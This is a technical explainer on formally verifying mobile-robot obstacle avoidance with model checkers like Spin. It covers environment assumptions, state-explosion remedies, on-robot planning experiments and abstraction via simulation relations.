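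Holzmann and Joshi found a safe way to ignore detail when model checking noughts and crosses. They had Spin match states by a number that is the same for all rotations and mirror images of a position, rather than by the board itself. This cut the search from 5,510 states to 771. It works because a rotated board offers the same moves, also rotated. A model of a robot in a round arena could similarly treat rotated positions as the same, but only if the obstacles look the same after the rotation.

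A search with hidden variables still runs the real code from one real state to the next, so any safety violation it finds is genuine. A liveness violation may be spurious, because Holzmann and Joshi's algorithm treats a cycle as closed when the search reaches a state that matches an earlier one, even if the hidden variables differ. Suppose we hide the example robot's weight and add a flag that is true when the last step changed the weight. After the first touch, the robot is at distance 3 with no turn so far and the flag set. After the second touch, all of this is true again. The search would report an endless cycle in which the weight keeps changing, although the weight rises from 1 to 2 and stays there.

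The modeller therefore has to decide which C variables carry information from one step to the next. For the robot with antennae, these include its position, heading and learned weights, and the contents of its signal filters. The modeller does not need to track the positions of the antenna tips if the program recalculates them at every step before using them.

### The cost of decimals

Embedded C allows accurate movement, but it also makes repeated states harder to recognise. By default, Spin compares the full stored value of a tracked variable, and two calculations that should give the same answer can differ slightly in their last digits. In ordinary C arithmetic, for instance, 0.1 + 0.2 does not exactly equal 0.3. So when a robot drives around the arena and returns to the same spot, Spin may treat this as a new state. A single four-byte decimal can take more than four billion values, so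 the search may run out of memory before it finds a repeated state.

One remedy is to calculate each step in full precision and round the result before storing it. The search is then exact for a robot whose position jumps to the nearest grid point after every step. With a grid of 0.01 units, rounding can shift each coordinate by up to 0.005 per step, which could add up to 5 units over a thousand steps. When the robot keeps the same heading, the errors can all have the same sign, as they did for the robot driving at 20°.

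Alternatively, the modeller can keep the full-precision position and use the rounded one only to check whether Spin has already visited a state. Rounding errors then no longer build up, but Spin may treat two positions as the same even though they lead to different outcomes. For example, the robot may just miss an obstacle from one position but touch it with an antenna from another less than a hundredth of a unit away, which changes the weight. If Spin reaches the first position before the second, it never explores the run in which the robot learns from that touch.

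## Which environments does a proof cover?

A proof by model checking covers only the environments that the model allows, called the environment class. In the last section, changing this class to let some obstacles come into range at distance 2 reversed two verdicts on the example robot, although its program stayed the same.

### Four ways to fix the environment

The simplest model contains a single map. A positive verdict means the property holds on that map from every starting state in the model. If someone moves a chair, the proof no longer applies. Chandler and colleagues avoid this problem by building a new model from each set of sensor readings, with no pre-computed data, so each verdict only has to cover what the robot senses at that moment.

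A model can also include a list of maps or situations, one of which is chosen nondeterministically at the start. In *Analysis and Verification of Complex Robot Systems using Behaviour-Based Control*, Kiekbusch (2016) represented environmental situations as automata that run in step with the automata for the robot's sensors and control software. The robot was an off-road vehicle whose control network has more than 400 components.

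The verdict covers every map on the list, but not mixtures of them. Suppose a modeller checks the example robot in two arenas, one where every obstacle comes into range at distance 3 and one where every obstacle comes into range at distance 2. In both arenas, once the robot has avoided an obstacle, it never touches one again. This can fail in an arena with both kinds of obstacle, because a weight of 2 is enough for obstacles that come into range at distance 3 but too low for one that comes into range at distance 2.

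A modeller can cover maps that nobody has drawn by stating a condition, such as a minimum gap between obstacles, and proving the property for every map that meets it. Infinitely many maps usually meet the condition, so someone first has to work out what it implies for the robot. Suppose one obstacle hides another directly behind it until the robot has cleared the first. The example robot clears an obstacle by the time it is 1 unit away. If the gap between the two obstacles is g units, the second is then at least 1 + g units away. So a gap of 2 units or more keeps D at 3, a gap of 1 allows D = 2, and no gap allows D = 1.

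The checker then only has to search a model with the right values of D, and its result applies to every arena with that spacing. But the result also depends on the argument about gaps, which the checker does not check. That argument fails if an obstacle can come into view from the side. Kirwan does without the map more systematically, by modelling the surroundings from the robot's point of view.

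The condition may also be that the environment agrees with a partial map. In *No-regret path planning for temporal logic tasks in partially-known environments* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the robot has a map with some unknown regions and cannot tell where one leads until it gets there.

The most permissive kind of model has no map and allows any environment behavior within stated limits. For example, D can change between 3 and 2 from one obstacle to the next. A proof in this model covers every arena that stays within the limits, including rooms where people move the furniture while the robot drives. A counterexample may rely on a sequence of obstacles that no real room could produce, so it needs more careful interpretation.

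### The example robot under each limit

D is the distance at which the robot first notices an obstacle, even if the obstacle was already there when the robot was much farther away. If the range finder misses a glass door, D = 1 for that door, however long the robot has been driving towards it.

| D may be | Most touches possible | Learned weight | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | never exceeds 2 | impossible |
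| 3 or 2 | 4 | never exceeds 4 | impossible |
| 3, 2 or 1 | no limit | can rise forever | impossible |
| 3, 2, 1 or 0 | no limit | can rise forever | possible |

Each touch adds 1 to the weight, and a weight of 4 is enough to avoid even a late obstacle. So with D = 3 or 2, the robot can touch at most four obstacles, regardless of the order in which early and late ones arrive.

An obstacle with D = 1 gives the robot no chance to turn. The robot touches it whether its weight is 4 or 400, and the weight goes up again. Unlike the example's rule, the real one (ICO learning) leaves the weight unchanged after a touch with no earlier warning, because the distant signal in the product is zero. The touches could still go on forever, but the weight would keep rising only if each touch followed a warning that came too late to help.

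The robot still cannot collide with anything, because every approach passes through distance 1, where the reflex acts. This argument does not depend on the weight, so it holds whether or not the robot has been trained. It fails if D can be 0, for example when someone puts a box down right against the robot. The first obstacle can then cause a collision, and learning would not prevent it.

### A cap on the weight can produce a false proof

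If D may be 1, the weight has no largest value, so the model is infinite. A search would continue until it ran out of memory. The obvious remedy is to cap the weight, say at 10, so that a touch at weight 10 leaves it at 10.

In the capped model, the weight can change at most ten times on any run, so the checker reports that F G(weight constant), the claim that the weight eventually settles, is true. The claim is false for the robot itself, because its weight has no cap and keeps increasing past 10 on a run where every obstacle has D = 1. If the robot's software had the same cap, the checker's result would be correct, although the robot would still touch every obstacle it met.

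A low cap can also cause the opposite mistake, a false alarm. Suppose D may be 3 or 2 and the modeller caps the weight at 3. When an obstacle appears at distance 2, the modelled robot turns by 3 units, touches it and learns nothing, because its weight is already at the cap. This can repeat forever, so the checker would report that the touching may never stop, although the real robot would reach weight 4 and stop touching obstacles.

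The modeller can easily detect both mistakes by also checking G(weight < 10), the claim that no run ever reaches the cap. If the claim holds, the cap never changes a step, so the verdicts are the same as they would be without it. The claim holds when D may be 3 or 2, since the weight never exceeds 4. It fails when D may be 1, so the modeller should not trust the result about settling in that case.

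Dinh and Holvoet discuss the same trade-off for distances and battery levels in *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*. Their checker can handle unbounded numbers, but it then searches only for counterexamples up to some length and may miss longer ones. Approximating these quantities as whole numbers with limits makes a complete search possible, but Dinh and Holvoet warn that, depending on the application, this might affect whether the results are valid.

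### How published work states its classes

Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, write the environment class as a temporal-logic formula. They do not check a finished controller. Instead, a program constructs one from a formula of the form

assumption ⇒ task

where the assumption describes how the robot's sensor readings may behave. It can restrict their starting values, how they may change from one step to the next, and what must keep happening. Kress-Gazit and colleagues call an environment admissible if it satisfies the assumption. In any other environment, the robot may do anything without making the formula false.

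In one example, a robot moves among 12 regions and looks for a character called Nemo in four of them. The example assumes that the robot does not see Nemo at first and that its "Nemo" reading cannot change while it is outside those four regions. These assumptions allow for a building without Nemo. But if the reading comes on in region 9, where the assumptions rule this out, the controller has no next step. The controller will probably also get stuck if someone moves the robot by hand to another region.

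The program treats the problem as a game in which the environment moves first at every step and the robot responds. It produces a controller only if the robot can complete the task no matter what an admissible environment does. Kress-Gazit and colleagues make this practical by restricting the formulas, so that the time needed grows with the cube of the number of states. For unrestricted LTL, the time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

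The restricted logic cannot express F G(weight constant), but it can express that something stays true forever after a definite event. For the example robot with D = 3 or 2, a designer could therefore write "after the fourth touch, the weight never changes", which is also a more useful guarantee. However, the designer would have to know the number four, which depends on the environment class.

A class can also include moving obstacles. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues, 2016) models a delivery robot that shares its lane with an oncoming obstacle and has static obstacles in the lanes on either side. The moving obstacle's speed can change at every move, up to a maximum. The researchers used UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks, to check that the robot is stationary whenever an obstacle is directly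 in front of it. This property, called passive safety, still allows the obstacle to run into the stationary robot.

The robot decides when to brake by comparing its distance from the obstacle with

v_robot · t + v_max · t + b

Here t is the robot's braking time, v_max is the highest obstacle speed it assumes, and b is a buffer for delayed information. Suppose the robot drives at 0.5 metres per second, needs 2 seconds to stop and assumes that obstacles move at no more than 0.2 metres per second. It starts braking when an obstacle is 1.4 metres plus the buffer away. If the obstacle approaches at 0.25 metres per second, it covers 0.1 metres more during braking than the robot allowed for, and only the buffer can make up the difference.

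Aniculaesei and colleagues then varied the obstacle's top speed in a simulator while the robot still assumed it was 0.2 metres per second. Collisions occurred when the obstacle was too fast, but also at permitted speeds when the robot reacted only to obstacles very close to it. The proof therefore needed both a speed limit for the obstacle and a large enough reaction distance for the robot. It also doesn't cover much of what happens in a busy corridor, because the model has only one moving obstacle, which cannot cross the robot's path from the side.

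Engineers often have such restrictions in mind without writing them down. Aminof, Murano and colleagues write theirs as inequalities in *Automatic Verification of Multi-Agent Systems in Parameterised Grid-Environments* (2016). For a square grid of side l with one rectangular obstacle, whose opposite corners are (u₁, u₂) and (v₁, v₂), they can require l ≥ 10 and 0 < uᵢ < vᵢ < l in both directions. These inequalities cover every rectangular "race track" of size 10 or more.

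People who run a warehouse are unlikely to read formulas like these, so *RoboWorld*, by Baxter, Carvalho and colleagues, proposes a restricted form of English for describing the robot's platform and the area where it will work. Software translates each document into a mathematical model of the environment. The model is highly nondeterministic because it represents every environment that meets the stated assumptions. Baxter and colleagues contrast this with earlier work that used grid maps, each of which describes one specific scenario. Their reason for recording assumptions is that a robot may not have time to steer away from an obstacle that is right next to it when it sets off. For the example robot, this means a first obstacle with D = 1 or 0, which no rule about gaps between obstacles would exclude.

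### One procedure for every map

The example robot was easy to check because someone had reduced all the maps to a few values of D. A better method would take any robot and any class of maps and decide whether the robot succeeds on every map in the class. *Parameterised Verification of Autonomous Mobile-Agents in Static but Unknown Environments* (Rubin, 2015) calls this the parameterised verification problem. The parameter is the map, which may be arbitrarily large.

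Rubin represents a map as a graph, a set of places joined by edges with labels such as "north". The robot has a fixed, finite set of internal states, so a learned weight fits only if it has finitely many values. It can move along an edge or test something about its position, but it cannot change the map. For a single robot, the procedure works as follows:

1. Translate the robot's program into an expression that describes all its possible sequences of moves and tests.
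2. Turn that expression into a logical formula that is true of a map exactly when the robot completes its task there from every starting place.
3. Decide whether the formula is true of every map in the class.

The last step is possible only for some classes. A theorem by Bruno Courcelle provides a method for every class that a suitable graph grammar can generate. The classes of lines, rings and trees qualify, but the class of grids does not. One robot that Rubin discusses leaves each junction by the next exit after the one it entered by. It explores every tree this way, and the procedure could prove this for any fixed limit on the number of exits per junction.

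No procedure can check every robot on grids of every size, even if there are no obstacles and the only question is whether the robot ever halts. This is because a robot on a grid can act as a computer. Its distance from the west wall stores one number, and its distance from the south wall stores another. A step east adds 1 to the first number, a step west subtracts 1, and touching the west wall shows that the number is zero. A program with two such counters can carry out any computation, given large enough numbers. A procedure that could decide whether any given robot halts would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

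Two robots on a line cause the same difficulty, because each robot's position can store one of the numbers. One robot that can write on the places it visits also causes it, even on a line. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (2017) reports that, for robots on rings of any size, both safety and reachability are undecidable when the robots' starting positions are given, meaning that no procedure answers every case correctly.

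These results matter for obstacle avoidance because a floor with obstacles is much more like a grid than a line. Aminof and colleagues found that two restrictions together make the problem decidable on grids. First, there must be a fixed maximum number of obstacles across all environments in the class, though the obstacles can be of any size and in any position. Second, the robots can move only relative to other things ("go east until you pass this wall"), not by an exact distance ("go one step east"). Under these restrictions, the procedure also handles several robots, and its memory use grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

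Both restrictions are needed to keep the problem decidable. Allowing exact steps makes it undecidable even on empty grids. Without a limit on obstacles, a robot in a regular city of blocks and streets can store a number as the count of blocks to its west. Some reactive behaviour can be described with relative moves, such as driving straight until an obstacle comes into view. But Aminof and colleagues also let their robots compare positions with every obstacle corner from anywhere on the grid, even through walls, which a small robot with antennae cannot do.

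These limits are less severe than they sound. If the arena is a grid with a maximum size and the robot has finitely many states, there are finitely many cases, and ordinary model checking can decide them all given enough time and memory. Even when the class of environments is unlimited, it may be possible to prove a particular robot correct. Lukin, Buzdalov and Shalyto examined 800 programs that a genetic algorithm produced for an agent that has only contact sensors and must find a target in an unknown area with finite obstacles. They verified that 231 of the programs are correct.

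A decidable problem can also take too long to solve. Rubin shows that the running time of the general procedure can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Dinh and Holvoet make the more basic objection that grids and graphs are low-fidelity models of real surroundings, so it is uncertain whether a result still holds once the robot is deployed.

### Assumptions that nothing satisfies

A formula of the form "assumption ⇒ property" is true whenever the assumption is false. Suppose we assume both that every obstacle comes into range at distance 3 and that the second obstacle comes into range at distance 2. No run satisfies both assumptions, so the checker will confirm any property, including that the robot never touches an obstacle and that it touches every obstacle.

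To check that the assumptions don't rule out every run, the modeller can have the checker try to prove that they fail on every run. That proof should fail and produce a counterexample, which is a run on which all the assumptions hold. Even then, the class of environments can be nearly empty. In an arena 2 metres across, a minimum gap of 3 metres leaves room for only one obstacle, so a proof for that class doesn't show how the robot handles two.

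A proof is more likely to leave out difficult environments when engineers add assumptions in response to counterexamples, as Dinh and Holvoet partly did for a drone that inspects pylons. Many of these assumptions are reasonable, such as that the drone's altitude increases when it takes off, but each one removes some runs from the check. After enough of them, the check may pass even if the controller would fail in the environments left out.

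A robot can also make an assumption about its environment false through its own behavior, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out. Suppose a designer assumes that obstacles keep coming into range and requires the robot to keep moving. A robot that parks in an empty corner meets no more obstacles, so the assumption is false on that run and the formula is true even though the robot has stopped. The movement requirement was meant to exclude robots that stay safe by standing still, but it has no effect here. The designer can fix this by assuming only that obstacles keep coming into range if the robot keeps moving. Parking no longer makes the assumption false, so the checker reports that the robot fails to keep moving.

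### Assumptions the robot cannot check

The example robot cannot tell in advance that D will always be at least 2. If D is 0, its first evidence that this assumption is wrong is the collision itself. Likewise, a robot cannot measure the gap behind an obstacle that blocks its view, or the speed of something not yet in range.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues assume that the robot's sensors always report the true state of the world. If a sensor misses an obstacle, the robot's readings may satisfy the proof's assumption about the environment even though the room violates it.

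Dinh and Holvoet state their assumptions about the output of the robot's perception software, such as its estimate of a distance. Software on the robot can check these assumptions against incoming data while the robot drives. But the proof then depends on the estimates, and someone still has to show how they relate to the actual distances.

An assumption about the room can still be usable if a person can check it. Someone with a tape measure can confirm that all the obstacles are at least 30 cm apart, even though the robot can't. Baxter and colleagues intend their documents partly for this purpose, since end users may have to ensure that the requirements are met.

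## How is the number of states kept manageable?

Suppose a modeller divides an arena into 100 × 100 cells, lets the robot face in any of 36 directions and gives its learned weight three possible values. With the obstacles in fixed places, the model has at most

100 × 100 × 36 × 3 = 1,080,000 states

Spin can search that many in a few seconds. But to cover every layout of five one-cell obstacles, the modeller has to add their positions to the state. There are about 8.3 × 10¹⁷ ways to place them, which brings the total to about 9 × 10²³ states. At a million states per second, the search would take about 28 billion years.

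The example robot avoids this because its model has no map. When every obstacle comes into range at distance 3, the robot has turned by its weight w at each step after that, so the distance and the weight describe the robot's state completely. Distances 0 to 3 and weights 0 to 2 give twelve combinations, and the robot reaches only eight of them, the same eight that Spin visited in the version with embedded C.

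Leaving out a variable can cause errors when obstacles may also come into range at distance 2. Leaving out how far the robot has turned shrinks the model from 18 states to 14. But a robot at distance 2 with weight 2 may have already turned by 2 units and will clear the obstacle, or it may have only just noticed the obstacle and will touch it. The smaller model treats both cases as the same state, so it includes touches that never happen. Anyone who simplifies a model therefore has to show that what they left out doesn't affect the property being checked. The other ways to deal with state explosion keep more of the original model, but each has its own drawbacks.

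### A coarser grid

Doubling the cell width and halving the number of headings cuts the single map from 1.08 million states to 135,000. The number of layouts of five obstacles falls about a thousandfold, to 8.1 × 10¹⁴, which is still far too many. These changes also make the model less precise.

The overtaking planner that Pagojus and colleagues built with Spin divides the road into squares 21 metres long. An oncoming car may be at either end of its square, and this imprecision can change the time available for overtaking by up to three seconds. To be safe, Pagojus and colleagues didn't let their car enter the squares next to the oncoming one.

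This margin can make a crash inevitable even when the car may have enough room to avoid one. Suppose the car has overtaken one vehicle and finds no gap in front of it. It could brake and drop back into its lane behind that vehicle, but the planner rejects this manoeuvre if it passes through a forbidden square. Pagojus and colleagues had to write a second model, without the margin, for cases like this one.

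Some other research on autonomous cars uses 5-metre segments. With segments this short, each vehicle would have about four times as many possible positions, and three vehicles would have about 64 times as many arrangements. Pagojus and colleagues expected a finer grid to make their planner too slow.

### Skipping what makes no difference

Partial-order reduction helps when several processes run side by side. If ten robots in ten separate rooms each take one step, they can do so in 3,628,800 orders. An ordinary search visits 1,024 states, one for each combination of robots that have and haven't moved. Since every order ends in the same state, partial-order reduction can follow just one order and visit only 11 states. The result is still exact as long as the steps don't affect each other and the property doesn't depend on their order.

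Partial-order reduction saves little for a single robot, because the robot senses, turns and learns in a fixed sequence and there are no other orders to skip. Most choices in its model concern its surroundings, such as whether the next obstacle comes into range at distance 3 or 2, and these lead to different outcomes. The overtaking planner has only one process, which works out the movements of all the vehicles. A modeller could split a robot into separate processes for its sensors, controller and motors, but partial-order reduction would then mostly remove states that the split had added.

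Symmetry reduction keeps one state from each group of states that behave alike, as with the rotated noughts-and-crosses boards. The figure of 8.3 × 10¹⁷ layouts already includes one such reduction, because it treats the five obstacles as interchangeable. Numbering them from 1 to 5 would give 120 times as many layouts. The square arena's eight rotations and reflections can reduce the count further by a factor of eight at most, to about 10¹⁷.

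The robot has to be symmetrical too. In the experiments in *Model Checking for Trustworthy Reasoning in Autonomous Driving* (Chandler, 2025), the models for starting from the left and the right of a dead end were mirror images. But the real robot veered strongly to the right when it was meant to drive straight, so Chandler tested it from both sides. Checking only left turns and relying on symmetry for right turns can miss a fault that the veer causes on one side.

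### Storing states in less memory

State compression stores each state in fewer bytes without losing information. It makes the search slower and doesn't reduce the number of states. *Model Checking Paxos in Spin* (2014) reports that compression helped to complete full searches of Paxos, a protocol by which a group of computers agrees on a value. On a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, a full search still became unmanageable once eight computers voted on the value. Compression can't make a full search feasible for the model with five movable obstacles either, because even one bit per state would take about 110 billion terabytes.

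Bitstate hashing uses close to one bit of memory per state, but it can miss states. The search starts with a long row of bits, all set to 0. A hash function converts each state's description into one or more positions in the row, and the search sets the bits there to 1. If it later reaches a state whose bits are all 1 already, it assumes that it has visited that state before. This is sometimes wrong, because other states may have set the same bits. The search then skips the new state and any states that can be reached only through it.

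The single map has 1.08 million states, and the search records them in a row of 134 million bits, which takes up 16 megabytes. If the hash function spreads the states evenly and uses one bit for each, the search should mistake about 4,300 new states for ones it has already visited. With three bits per state, the expected number falls to about four, which is a small loss unless the robot hits an obstacle in one of those states.

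Any violation found with bitstate hashing is genuine, because the search reached it through real steps of the model. In the Paxos experiments, bitstate hashing produced a counterexample in almost every case where too few computers were available for a majority. But when the search found no error, the result had "little meaning", because the search didn't cover enough of the states, even with a larger table and more bits per state.

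### Searching only part of the model

A bounded search examines runs only up to a fixed number of steps. If the example robot may meet obstacles at distance 3 or 2, its weight can reach 4, but this takes at least eight steps because it requires four late obstacles and each takes two steps. A search limited to seven steps would find no violation of "the weight never exceeds 3", although the claim is false.

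A bounded search can still prove a safety property if its limit is high enough. The robot's model has 18 states, and the shortest path to any of them never visits the same state twice, so a search of every run up to 17 steps reaches them all. For a large model, the necessary limit may be unknown.

Statistical model checking runs the model at random many times and estimates the probability that a run satisfies the property. To be within ε of the true probability, with a chance of at most δ of being wrong, it is enough to make

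n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. For an error of 1 percentage point and 95% confidence, n is about 18,400, whether the model has eight states or 9 × 10²³.

Showing that failures are rare takes many more runs. If n runs all succeed, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. We would therefore need about three million runs without a collision to conclude that fewer than one run in a million ends in a collision. Each run also has to end, so the method can't directly test whether the learned weight eventually settles permanently.

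The modeller must also give every choice a probability, and the estimate depends on these probabilities. If the modeller assumes that one obstacle in a thousand comes into range late, the result doesn't apply to a building where one in ten does. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM needs the same probabilities but usually calculates its result from all the states, so state explosion is a problem again. Pagojus and colleagues considered PRISM for unpredictable traffic, but chose Spin as a simpler first approach.

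### Three seconds to compile

The overtaking planner was too slow for real driving because it had to compile a new program for each plan. It inserted the latest sensor readings into a Promela template, and Spin turned the result into a C program. Compiling this program took about 3 seconds and the search took about 20 milliseconds, so a smaller model would have saved almost no time.

In the 3 seconds needed for planning, the car covers 21 metres at its default speed of 25.2 km/h, and so does an oncoming car. The gap between them would therefore close by 42 metres, or two squares. Pagojus and colleagues avoided this by pausing the simulator during planning, so their average of at least 40 km before a crash applies only to a simulation that stops while the car plans. To limit the pauses, the car replanned only when it sensed new vehicles or had no actions left.

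### A model checker on the robot

In *Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2023), Chandler, Porr and colleagues removed the compilation step by writing a small model checker into the robot's C++ program. The states and transitions never change, so nothing needs compiling while the robot drives. For each new plan, the robot uses its latest sensor readings only to decide which states are safe.

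The robot was a modified AlphaBot, a cheap two-wheeled platform. Its computer was a Raspberry Pi 3 Model B with four 1.2 GHz cores and 1 gigabyte of memory. Its only sensor for obstacles was a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances in all directions about five times a second.

The model has no grid. Its states are places where the robot could be after carrying out a few tasks, relative to where it is now. The tasks are driving straight and turning 90° to the left or right. This gives a tree of 15 states with eight possible plans:

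| Length | Tasks | Number of plans | When the robot considers them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | turn left or right, drive on | 2 | at least one side is clear |
| 3 steps | turn twice the same way, drive back | 2 | both sides have an obstacle within 0.5 m |
| 4 steps | turn, drive sideways, turn either way, drive on | 4 | neither side is clear, but at least one has 0.5 m of room |

The 2023 paper leaves out the final return to straight driving and so counts one to three steps. When an obstacle appears ahead, the planner works as follows:

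1. It shifts all the points in the scan towards the robot, as if the robot had already driven up to the obstacle and stopped at a safe distance.
2. It looks for points in a strip on each side, a little wider than the robot. If a strip is empty, the robot can turn that way and drive on.
3. If both strips contain a point less than 0.5 metres away, the robot is boxed in and has to turn round. The model assumes that the way back is safe.
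4. Otherwise, the planner shifts the points again, as if the robot had driven sideways, and looks for points ahead of and behind its new position.
5. A depth-first search looks for a path through safe states to one from which the robot can go back to driving straight. The tasks along this path are the plan.

Suppose a wall is 0.9 metres ahead and the safe distance is 0.2 metres, so the planner moves every point 0.7 metres closer. A point on the left wall that was 0.8 metres ahead and 0.4 metres to the left is now 0.1 metres ahead and still 0.4 metres to the left, so it is in the left strip. If there is a similar point 0.3 metres to the right, both sides are blocked within 0.5 metres, and the robot turns round.

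As in the overtaking planner, the plan is a counterexample to the claim that no such path exists. The search needs to visit at most 15 states, however cluttered the room is.

### How well it worked

In the first two trials, planning took 9.22 and 10.87 milliseconds. Chandler later timed 92 plans while the robot drove freely around a small enclosure:

| Length of plan | Plans | Mean time (ms) | Longest time (ms) |
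|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 42 | 6.6 | 14.1 |
| 3 steps | 32 | 7.7 | 12.2 |
| 4 steps | 18 | 11.5 | 21.6 |

Four-step plans take longer because the planner must examine more strips. All the times are well below Chandler's limit of 100 milliseconds, a delay that some researchers consider too long for a fast-moving car. Chandler estimated that the search used at most 2.9 kilobytes of memory. The scanner causes a longer delay than the planner because up to 200 milliseconds can pass before the next scan shows a new obstacle.

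The group also tried simulating each sequence of tasks in a physics engine. This was fast enough in simple scenes, but in cluttered ones the simulation time varied too much for a robot with a slow processor. The model checker avoids this problem because it processes the points in a scan instead of simulating each object.

Chandler compared the planner with a reactive robot that plans only one step ahead: it turns right if the obstacle is on its left and otherwise turns left. In a cul-de-sac with three walls, each did 15 runs from each of three starting positions. The planner's paths inside the cul-de-sac were significantly shorter (p < 0.001, medium effect size).

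The reactive robot had three collisions in these runs and the planner had none. This is weak evidence that the planner is safer. If both methods were equally likely to collide, all three collisions would involve the reactive robot about one time in eight. Chandler also counted collisions by ear and notes that some may have been too quiet to hear.

The enclosure, which Chandler calls a playground, contained one free-standing object and a cul-de-sac. Each method controlled the robot for two five-minute runs. The reactive robot spent 89 seconds of one run and 79 seconds of the other in the cul-de-sac, and collided six times in total. The planning robot had no collisions. In one run it never went back to the cul-de-sac, and in the other it approached three times and spent 12 seconds getting away. Once, it needed three plans in a row.

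### What a short search leaves out

Each plan is safe only if the surroundings stay still and the errors in movement and sensing stay within the limits that Chandler and colleagues assume. The model does not include a person who steps into a clear strip after the scan. The robot's turns are never exactly 90°, so the strips include some extra room. In one of nine runs on a second robot with a newer scanner, "ghost" points in the scan caused the robot to avoid something that wasn't there.

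Even when these assumptions hold, the search covers only the period between one scan and the robot's return to straight driving. A proof about all runs would also have to cover one plan following another, possibly forever.

Chandler and colleagues fill part of this gap with a pen-and-paper argument. A robot caught in a corner alternates between left and right turns. None of the eight plans has a left turn immediately followed by a right turn, or the reverse, and every plan ends with straight driving. So the robot can never make two opposite turns in a row, no matter how many plans it carries out.

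The argument doesn't exclude other loops. In a narrow corridor closed at both ends, for example, the robot would drive to one end, be boxed in, turn round and do the same at the other end. It would repeat this forever, even though each plan is safe and the checker correctly approves it. Chandler and colleagues acknowledge that their robot could get trapped between parallel walls by repeating three-step plans.

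The checker can't discover such a loop because its model is a tree, which has no cycles. Chandler and colleagues chose this structure to keep the search from running in a cycle. But every violation of a liveness property in a finite model involves a cycle, so this model can't represent such a violation. To find the loop in the corridor, a checker would need a model that includes both ends. The same limit would apply to a robot that learns. A plan of at most four tasks might not include any touches, so a search of such plans couldn't show whether the learned weight eventually settles.

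Planning further ahead takes longer. Chandler extended the planner to drive around an obstacle to a goal one metre away, by repeating the short search from wherever the previous one ended. With no cap on repetitions, planning took 57.4 milliseconds on average and up to 120.3, exceeding the 100-millisecond limit. With at most five repetitions, it took 35.5 milliseconds on average and up to 83.7, but a plan might then stop short of the goal. Both versions reached the goal in all 30 of their runs. Chandler didn't test either version in narrow passages or among many obstacles, and expects planning to exceed the limit when the goal is more steps away.

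## Which claims survive abstraction?

A simplified (abstract) model is useful only if we know which of its results also hold for the detailed (concrete) model it replaces. With the right link between the two, a claim about every run, such as "the robot never collides", is true of the concrete model whenever it is true of the abstract one. If it is false of the abstract model, it may still be true of the concrete one. A claim that some run exists, such as "the robot can get out of this corner", is false of the concrete model whenever it is false of the abstract one, but if it is true of the abstract model, it may still be false of the concrete one.

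### Matching the states of two models

When every obstacle comes into range at distance 3, the example robot has eight reachable states, which we can write as (distance, weight). Suppose a modeller stops recording the exact weight and records only whether it is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or more). Five states remain:

| Abstract state | Concrete states it stands for | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
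| (3, low) | (3, 0), (3, 1) | (2, low) |
| (2, low) | (2, 0), (2, 1) | (1, low) |
| (1, low) | (1, 0), (1, 1) | (3, low) or (3, high) |
| (3, high) | (3, 2) | (2, high) |
| (2, high) | (2, 2) | (3, high) |

In (1, low), the robot touches the obstacle, which raises its weight either from 0 to 1, which is still low, or from 1 to 2, which is high. The abstract model no longer distinguishes weight 0 from weight 1, so it has to allow both next states.

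The link that makes such a model trustworthy is a simulation relation. Orna Grumberg's tutorial *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking* gives the standard definition. A relation H pairs concrete states s with abstract states a, and it is a simulation relation if it meets three conditions:

1. **Start states.** For every concrete start state s, there is an abstract start state a with H(s, a).
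2. **Labels.** If H(s, a), the same basic facts are true in s and a, so L(s) = L(a).
3. **Steps.** If H(s, a) and there is a concrete step s → s′, then there is an abstract step a → a′ with H(s′, a′).

The table meets all three. The robot starts in (3, 0), which belongs to the abstract start state (3, low). "The robot is touching something" is true in both states grouped into (1, low) and in none of the others. Each of the robot's eight steps matches an abstract step. For example, the step from (1, 0) to (3, 1) matches the one from (1, low) to (3, low).

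The second condition limits which labels we can use. "The weight is 1" cannot be a label here, because it is true in (3, 1) and false in (3, 0), which both belong to (3, low). The third condition applies in one direction only, so the abstract model may contain steps that the robot cannot take. If it also holds in the other direction, the relation is a bisimulation, like the one that let us safely treat rotated noughts-and-crosses boards as the same.

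*Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) gives a method for building abstract models that always meet the conditions. The modeller chooses a function h that maps each concrete state to an abstract one. The abstract model then has only the steps that the third condition requires, so it has a step from a to b exactly when at least one concrete state in a has a step to a concrete state in b. An abstract state is a start state when it contains at least one concrete start state. This method is called existential abstraction, and the table above is an example.

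Applying the recipe literally would require building the concrete model first, which may be too large to build. Clarke and colleagues therefore work from the program text and abstract each condition in it separately, which can add steps to the abstract model. Suppose a program allows an action only if the weight is above 0 and even. A weight of 1 meets the first condition and a weight of 0 meets the second, so each condition is possible for "low". The method would then allow the action from "low", although no low weight meets both conditions. The extra steps can cause false alarms, but they don't break the simulation relation. Clarke and colleagues used abstractions of this kind to verify an arithmetic circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

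### Why claims about every run carry over

If a simulation relation links a concrete model to an abstract one, every LTL formula that is true of all abstract runs is true of all concrete runs. The proof builds an abstract run to match any given concrete run s₀, s₁, s₂, …

1. By the first condition, there is an abstract start state a₀ with H(s₀, a₀).
2. Suppose we have reached a state aᵢ with H(sᵢ, aᵢ). The concrete run continues with the step sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁, so by the third condition there is an abstract step aᵢ → aᵢ₊₁ with H(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁). Repeating this gives an endless abstract run a₀, a₁, a₂, …
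3. By the second condition, both runs have the same labels at every position.
4. Whether an LTL formula is true of a run depends only on the labels along it. The formula is true of the abstract run by assumption, so it is true of the concrete run too.

This argument does not require the concrete model to be finite. A finite abstract model can therefore prove claims about a robot whose weight has no upper limit or whose position varies continuously, provided someone has shown that the three conditions hold.

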